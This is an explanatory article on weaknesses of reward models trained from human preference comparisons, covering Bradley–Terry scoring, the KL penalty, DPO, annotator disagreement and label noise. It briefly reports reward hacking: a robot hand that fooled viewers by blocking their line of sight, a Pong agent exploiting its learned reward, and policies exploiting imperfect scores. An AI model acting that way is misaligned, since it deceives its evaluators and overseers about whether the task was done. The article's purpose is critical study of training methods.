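# Criticisms of learning reward models from human preference comparisons

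## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons, and what does the method assume?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a clear explanation or a kind reply. For language models, the systems behind chat assistants, RLHF usually uses two neural networks. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The policy is the language model that the developers want to improve. Annotators, usually paid contractors, read two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the record of that choice is called a preference comparison. The reward model learns from these comparisons, and the policy then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

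Critics object that human choices are noisy, that people disagree with each other and sometimes prefer the worse answer, and that a learned score becomes unreliable under heavy optimisation. Several of these critics build such systems themselves. Each objection concerns a specific step of the method or an assumption behind it.

### From two answers to a trained policy

Developers start from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers that people wrote. They then go through four steps.

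1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. An annotator reads them and picks the better one.
3. The developers train the reward model to predict the annotators' picks.
4. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The method is affordable because no person reads the answers in the fourth step. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. They can also use the score without training the policy further. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the developers keep the one the reward model scores highest.

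The older approach was to write the reward by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer can write a reward as a function of the robot's sensors, but the robot will often maximise that function without doing what anyone wanted. Demonstrations do not help when people cannot perform the task themselves, and scoring every attempt takes far too much human time when training runs for hundreds or thousands of hours. A learned reward needs human judgment on only a small sample of the attempts.

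The evidence for using comparisons instead of absolute ratings is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. When they fitted reward models to both kinds of data, comparisons did much better on simulated robotics, but neither was consistently better on Atari video games. Ratings also show how much better one answer is than another, which a bare choice does not. But Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ratings take more mental effort, are often poorly calibrated, and vary more between annotators. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone now trains on pairwise choices, and when annotators have rated the strength of a preference on a scale, developers usually reduce the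 ratings to "chosen" and "rejected".

### How the method reached language models

In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. With 700 such comparisons, simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward, and one learned to do backflips from 900. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language, using summaries of Reddit posts, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the direct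 ancestor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs. Annotators preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. By 2023, developers had used some version of the method to train GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat.

Those gains are large, and any criticism has to be compatible with them. But both language studies measured them mainly by human preference, which was also the source of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues checked their result with new annotators who had supplied none of that data and who preferred the new model at about the same rate as the original annotators. This rules out a model that merely fits the quirks of 40 people, but not a mistake that most people share.

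### The mathematics of one comparison

To turn choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$,

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

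Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives $A$ a score of 3 and $B$ a score of 1. The gap is 2, and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so the model predicts that annotators will choose $A$ 88% of the time. It would predict an even split for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 98% for a gap of 4.

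Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the developers minimise

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over all comparisons in the dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose $A$ and 2.13 if the annotator chose $B$. The slope of the loss matters more for what follows. It is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so a choice that goes against the current scores pushes on them about seven times as hard as one that agrees with them. If that choice was a slip, the slip gets the harder push.

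The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves every prediction the same. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Comparisons therefore cannot fix an absolute level of quality. Two terrible answers and two excellent ones can produce identical data, and an answer that scores 5 on one prompt need not be better than an answer that scores 3 on another. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. A score is also not the probability that an answer is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns.

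The best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds with which people chose $A$, so it measures how reliably people pick an answer, not how much good the answer does. A trivial improvement that 98% of annotators notice produces a gap of about 4. Casper and colleagues give a case where this reverses the right order. Option A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator sees its value in only 40% of cases and judges it worthless in the rest. Even if the overlooked cases really were worthless, B would average 4. Yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of case will score A higher by about 0.4.

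### The KL penalty, and training without a reward model

In the fourth step the developers do not simply maximise the score. They choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of its starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of an answer. An answer that the policy now gives ten times as often as before costs $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$ points. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the charge. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy close to the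 sort of text on which the reward model learned.

The number $\beta$ decides how far the policy leans on the score. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For the earlier gap of 2, full optimisation multiplies the odds of $A$ against $B$ by about 7 when $\beta = 1$, by 55 when $\beta = 0.5$, and by nearly 500 million when $\beta = 0.1$. Errors in the score grow in the same way, so at $\beta = 0.1$ an error of only 0.5 in the gap shifts the odds by a factor of about 150. A reward model can therefore predict most choices correctly and still be a poor target for optimisation.

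Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the need for a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the score as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because only differences between scores matter. The loss is the same as before, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO is simpler to run, but it keeps the data and the choice model, so most of the objections still apply. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, distinguish two approximations in standard RLHF. The first reduces pairwise choices to individual scores, and the second relies on a reward model to score answers unlike those in its training data. DPO removes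 the second but keeps the first. The drawback is that DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it gets no signal about good answers that the set leaves out.

### What has to be true

For the score to stand for what people want, six things have to hold, at least roughly.

1. A stable preference exists. The annotator would choose the same way tomorrow, and the choices do not run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can represent a circle. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the licence for a single score to a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires this kind of order among other conditions, and they doubt that people meet them. Some datasets could not show the problem if it were there: pairs that come from one person's ranking of nine answers never form a circle.

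2. The choice reveals the preference. RLHF takes this idea from the economics of revealed preference. A record of the choice leaves out the reason for it, however. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the point that the label does not show which qualities decided the matter, so the reward model has to work them out from patterns across many examples and may settle on superficial ones.

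3. Errors are random. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the gap. Slips of that kind largely cancel in a big dataset. A shared leaning towards, say, confident-sounding answers does not cancel, and in the data it looks exactly like a preference.

4. One score fits everyone. The formula has no term for who made the choice. If 60% of annotators firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, the reward model learns the same gap as it would from a crowd of people who all waver.

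5. The annotator can tell which answer is better. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it, because the viewers could not see the difference.

6. The score stays valid under optimisation. Training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those the annotators compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

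Some departures from these assumptions are easier for developers to repair than others, and Casper and colleagues sort the problems on that basis. They call a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Tractable problems include careless mistakes by annotators and missing information, as in the robot-hand example. Fundamental problems include the difficulty of judging hard tasks, the ease with which people can be misled, the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function, and the tendency of policies to exploit an imperfect score. They class four of the five problems they locate in the reward model itself as fundamental. They call the distinction soft, and it does not measure severity. An unfixed tractable problem may do more harm than a fundamental one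 does in an ordinary chat assistant.

By that definition, a developer must get the reward from another source to eliminate a fundamental problem. A verifiable reward comes from checking the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches or software passes a test, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this practice as part of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A rubric reward comes from grading an answer against a written list of criteria, usually with an LLM judge.

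## How often do annotators disagree with one another and with themselves?

Two annotators comparing the same answers often choose differently, and one annotator who sees the same pair again may not repeat the earlier choice. Disagreement between annotators calls into question the assumption that one score fits everyone, while inconsistency within one annotator raises the more basic question of whether there was a stable preference to record. Developers usually pay for only one choice per comparison, so most preference datasets cannot reveal either problem. The evidence comes from the minority of projects that paid several people to judge the same pair, and from a handful that asked the same person again.

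### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons in which two annotators make the same choice. Two people who flip coins will agree half the time, so a rate of 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that would arise if each annotator kept their usual mix of answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If annotators must pick one of two answers and each side wins equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, and raw agreement of 72% gives a kappa of 0.44. By a common convention, values between 0.41 and 0.60 count as "moderate". Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of annotators. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalises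 the square of the distance, so that a clash between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as a clash between 0 and 1. Weighted and unweighted values are not comparable.

Random error and differences in taste can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each annotator misses it independently with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $p_o = (1-e)^2 + e^2$, and 72% agreement means that each of them errs about 17% of the time. Now suppose instead that nobody errs, that everyone agrees on 44% of the comparisons, and that firm tastes split people evenly on the other 56%. Agreement is again 72%. Asking the same people a second time would distinguish the two cases, because their repeat choices would match only 72% of the time if error is the cause but every time if taste is.

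### Agreement rates from 2020 to 2026

In the 2020 summarisation project, annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as the annotators did among themselves. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. When the researchers discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have exposed oversights or simply led people to conform, but either way many of their conflicting judgements were not firmly held.

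The InstructGPT team reported similar figures two years later. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the team's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower average agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and calls this poor. The researchers selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their choices, hoping that a large and varied dataset would make up for less checking. The 63% comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were worse than the rest because their reward model also scored several points lower on them.

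Later projects with expert annotators have found agreement rates close to the early ones. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Raw agreement was 71.4%, Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, and all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was highest for law and regulation, at 0.503, and lowest for the arts, at 0.348. The practical ceiling for a model trained on these choices is higher than the 71.4% given in the paper, because two error-prone people agree with each other less often than either agrees with the right answer. If error explained all the disagreement, a perfect model would match about 83% of individual choices.

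Measured disagreement also depends on how a study treats ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators who could declare a tie judged 120 pairs and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Where both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68. Much of the apparent conflict in such data is over whether the difference between two answers is large enough to mention. A forced choice hides this because annotators who see no difference still have to pick a winner.

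The published figure depends even more on when the researchers measured it. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset with ratings of individual answers, reports a weighted kappa for helpfulness of 0.465 in the initial annotations and 0.706 after at least two rounds of human review. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.890. They collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart. This kind of filtering raises kappa even though the individual judgments stay the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 by removing the 13% of pairs on which their annotators disagreed most. A finished dataset can therefore have a kappa of 0.9 even if its annotators disagreed a good deal.

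### What annotators disagree about

Researchers usually merge several annotators' choices into a majority label and treat the dissenters as mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with the individual judgments behind two datasets whose creators had released only the merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both answers from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two ratings served as the preference. The prompts came mainly from real conversations with chatbots.

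Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is well below the 0.706 for the dataset's published ratings, but it includes high-disagreement pairs that the dataset's creators had removed, and it is based on differences between two ratings, which carry the noise of both.

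These percentages also depend on the number of annotators, since one dissenter in four is enough for a pair to count as divergent. Four people with identical tastes who each erred 17% of the time would split on about half of all pairs. Four votes also can't show how a larger population divides, because a three-to-one result is consistent with both an even split and near-unanimity. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides better data for that, with 25 annotators on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts.

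To find out why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns sum to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other starts playing the part | 20% | 22% |
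| Length | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? 356 words against 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two regional styles of hot pot, compared feature by feature or under a heading for each | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one answer objects and the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
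| Refusal for inability | A garbled sum, which one answer declares impossible and the other tries to interpret | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A question in number theory, to which the answers name two different algorithms | 14% | 24% |

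Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or the reading of an unclear prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not annotator error, contrary to the assumption behind majority labels. The table supports a weaker claim, that the answers in most divided pairs differ in some way that could be a matter of taste. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with one another about those causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. When one answer is six times as long as the other, annotators might disagree because they have different settled views about length, or because they have no settled view and their choices vary from day to day.

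### How reward models score divided pairs

Whatever its cause, disagreement is information a reward model could use. If annotators split evenly, the two answers should receive nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, one on majority labels and one on every individual choice, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. On about 500 held-out pairs per dataset, they recorded the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

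| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Annotators diverged strongly | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

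On MultiPref, the reward models were as confident about pairs that annotators disagreed on as about pairs they agreed on, and even more confident when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. On HelpSteer2, confidence on pairs with disagreement was between the levels for agreed preferences and ties, slightly closer to the level for agreed preferences.

This result is unsurprising for models trained on majority labels, since a three-to-one vote and a four-to-zero vote produce the same label. Training on every annotator's choice should have helped, because a Bradley–Terry model that fitted the data perfectly would give the majority's preferred response in a three-to-one pair a probability of 0.75. But the models trained this way became less confident in general, rather than specifically on pairs where annotators disagreed. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore doesn't fully explain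 the failure, which also lies in how the models generalised to new pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores could identify pairs that divide annotators. They used AUROC, on which guessing earns 0.5 and perfect detection earns 1. The single-score models they trained reached between 0.44 and 0.49, and two published reward models reached 0.49 and 0.40, so the gap was no better than guessing. A model that predicted a mean and a variance for each answer reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred answer as accurately as the standard models. The text of the answers therefore contains a weak signal of controversy, which a single score discards.

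### Asking the same person twice

If lasting tastes cause most disagreement, the pairs that divide two people on one occasion should divide them again on another. Dsouza and Kovatchev ran something close to this test, using 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and 33 annotators recruited through a graduate computer science course. Each pair had two annotators, who each judged it at two different times, once by rating the answers separately and once by choosing between them.

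Annotators agreed with themselves only slightly more than they agreed with each other. Two people making direct choices gave the same verdict 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. One person's separate ratings implied the same verdict as their direct choice 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either side, agreement rises to 81% between people and 88% within one person.

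The pairs that annotators disagreed on also changed with the format. The amount of disagreement on a pair in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found very few pairs that were ambiguous in both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement depends mainly on the pair and its judges' settled tastes. The test is imperfect, though, because rating and choosing are different tasks and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

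*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) describes a study in which people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). This rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called the answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

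These participants should have been unusually good judges, since the questions were their own and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, but about a quarter of their strong preferences had changed three days later. The sample is small, so a rate of 58.6% from 29 comparisons is statistically compatible with anything from about 41% to 74%. The 75 observations are also not independent, because they came from only ten people. A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so the 24 changed verdicts may not all be reversals. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

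The 68% rate at which annotators repeated their own choices falls within the range of most agreement rates between people, 63% to 77%. If annotators in general agree with themselves about as often as with others, differences of taste may explain little of the disagreement. However, the figures come from different people and different material, so they are not directly comparable.

Annotators can be fairly consistent with themselves even when they disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, yet the correlation between different annotators was only 0.445 for similarity of meaning. This pattern would be expected if each annotator applied a steady standard that others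 did not share. However, one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and judging similarity is a narrower task than judging which answer is better.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies survey research to annotation. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what amounted to random answers. They had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

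Psychologists have found that even people with some basis for a preference often construct one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B and then rate B higher, or react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. Such a preference is real when the person expresses it, but a change of wording or context can produce a different one.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotation responses into four types and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some people rated an identical answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The researchers classified 44 such cases, all with ratings at least 15 points apart.

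| Type of response | Example from PRISM | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 by one person | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms one on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
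| Measurement artefact: the task misfires | A reply that merely repeats the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The proportions do not estimate how common each type is, because the table leaves out everyone who gave the same rating twice. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes, but one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that they could not imagine anyone having a preference about such content. A retest also cannot catch every problem. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while answering different questions.

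To see how widespread inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs were inconsistent (35.7%), and the median annotator was inconsistent on 36.7% of their pairs.

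Neither headline figure is reliable. The paper gives a mean difference of 23.7 points across all the PRISM pairs. If four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by about 59 on average to produce that mean, but the 44 classified cases average 35. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations concern requests that differ in substance, so a gap of 15 points may be appropriate.

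When an annotator rated two requests with equivalent meaning, the ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of the 281 observations, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. When one request was clearly worse than the other, annotators put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of observations. These results come from 100 people rating only seven pairs of requests, three of them equivalent.

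The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Purely random errors would not shift the average in one direction like this. The scale may explain part of the difference, however, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The verdicts therefore depend on which annotators are kept, but the reversals do not show that the remaining annotators are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

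These are all ratings, while most reward models learn from choices between two answers. An annotator who is 20 points stricter on Tuesday than on Monday will give inconsistent ratings but still make the same choice between two answers, because both lose 20 points. The "Hello" case might only reflect this kind of change in strictness. The October retest repeated actual choices, so despite its size it is more direct evidence about RLHF.

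### What an unstable choice can still convey

Defenders of current practice can accept most of this evidence because annotators choose more reliably when one answer is clearly better, as both the retest and the summarisation project found. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many RLHF tasks have a clearly better answer. They expect inconsistency mostly in ambiguous or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or a piece of advice is appropriate. They also argue that inattention does not explain everything, since annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted inconsistency.

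An unstable choice can also be informative. Someone with a weak preference for A might pick it over B in 75% of contexts, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a gap of about 1.1 between their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues call training on such data defensible, but they object that the same 75% could come from a person who has no view about the content and reacts to the wording or to which answer came first.

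Some of these possibilities do more harm than others. An annotator who has no preference and picks at random pushes the gap towards zero, which is the right value for two equally good greetings. A habit of picking the first answer also becomes random error if the developers shuffle the order. Wording is different because it is part of the answer. If annotators with no view about the substance respond to a turn of phrase, the reward model can learn to score the phrase, and collecting more choices of the same kind will only reinforce this.

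## How much does label noise damage the reward model?

If annotators often slip, a preference dataset contains many wrong choices, and the reward model learns from all of them. The best reply is that random errors average out. If independent slips explain why the researchers in the 2020 summarisation project agreed only 73% of the time, each of them was right about 84% of the time. A majority vote would be right about 93% of the time with three such annotators and 97% with five. Developers who collect only one choice per pair still get some of this benefit, because the reward model learns from many similar pairs and the correct choices outnumber the slips.

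This calculation treats every comparison as equally easy. Suppose instead that annotators pick the better answer 88% of the time on most pairs, but only 40% of the time on a misleading fifth of them. Two annotators would still agree on 73% of all pairs, but a majority of five would now be right only 85% of the time. On the misleading pairs, the majority would pick the better answer 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single annotator. A very large panel would get nearly all the misleading pairs wrong, and its overall accuracy would fall to 80%.

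### What random flips do to the scores

The simplest model of label noise reverses each recorded choice with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $p$ be the probability that annotators would choose answer $A$ without noise. The dataset shows $A$ as the winner either when they chose $A$ and no flip occurred, or when they chose $B$ and a flip did:

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

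Given enough data, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a reward gap of $\log\big(p'/(1-p')\big)$. With 20% of choices flipped, the gaps shrink as follows.

| True gap | Chance of choosing A without noise | Chance with 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 1.32 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 79.98% | 1.39 |

$A$ still comes out ahead every time, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. But no answer can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, so the learned reward gap never exceeds 1.39, and the reward model penalizes a disastrous flaw little more than a moderate one.

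Label noise compresses large score gaps more than small ones, which matters once the policy has to trade reward against the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, full optimisation on the true scores would multiply the odds of the better answer by 55 for a gap of 2 and by about 3,000 for a gap of 4. On the noisy scores, the factors are about 7 and 14. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 roughly restores the first factor but raises the second to only about 200, and no single value of $\beta$ restores both.

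Uneven compression can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose annotators compare $A$ only with $C$, and $A$ is truly 4 points better. They also compare $B$ with $M$ and $M$ with $C$. $B$ is truly 1.5 points better than $M$, and $M$ is 1.5 points better than $C$, so $B$ is 3 points better than $C$. With 20% of labels flipped, the reward model learns a gap of 1.32 between $A$ and $C$, but it learns 0.80 for each of the two smaller gaps, which puts $B$ 1.60 above $C$. It therefore scores $B$ above $A$, although $A$ is truly 1 point better.

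### Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can test these predictions by flipping labels on purpose. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, which ignores how much higher it is. The models did become less confident, which was partly an improvement on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. Because the original model was overconfident, flipping 30% of the labels cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

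In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap halved with 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The formula above predicts that small gaps halve at 25%, between these two results.

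Wu then used the corrupted reward models for best-of-n selection, choosing from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the selected answers with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Every corrupted model's own scores still rose with n, because the highest score in a larger sample is higher on average whatever the scores measure. A developer who watches only the learned reward will therefore see apparent progress even if the reward model is useless. Wu's grader was also trained on HH-RLHF, so the test cannot measure the damage done by the dataset's original errors.

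In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2, a dataset that grades each preference on seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some of the grades with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Grades replaced at random | Choices reversed (approximate) | RewardBench accuracy |
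|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43%, with 14% ties | 0.532 |

Replacing half of the grades with random ones reverses only about a fifth of the choices, because a random grade often favors the same response as the original. Shifting grades by a single level did almost no harm, and accuracy was 0.846 even when every grade was shifted. Accuracy across the shifted datasets ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no steady trend, so the drop to 0.804 at 25% random grades may be partly chance, but the drop to 0.757 is too large to be explained by chance. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, 25% random grades made almost no difference (0.655 against 0.654). The models used a loss designed for graded preferences, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model might be affected differently.

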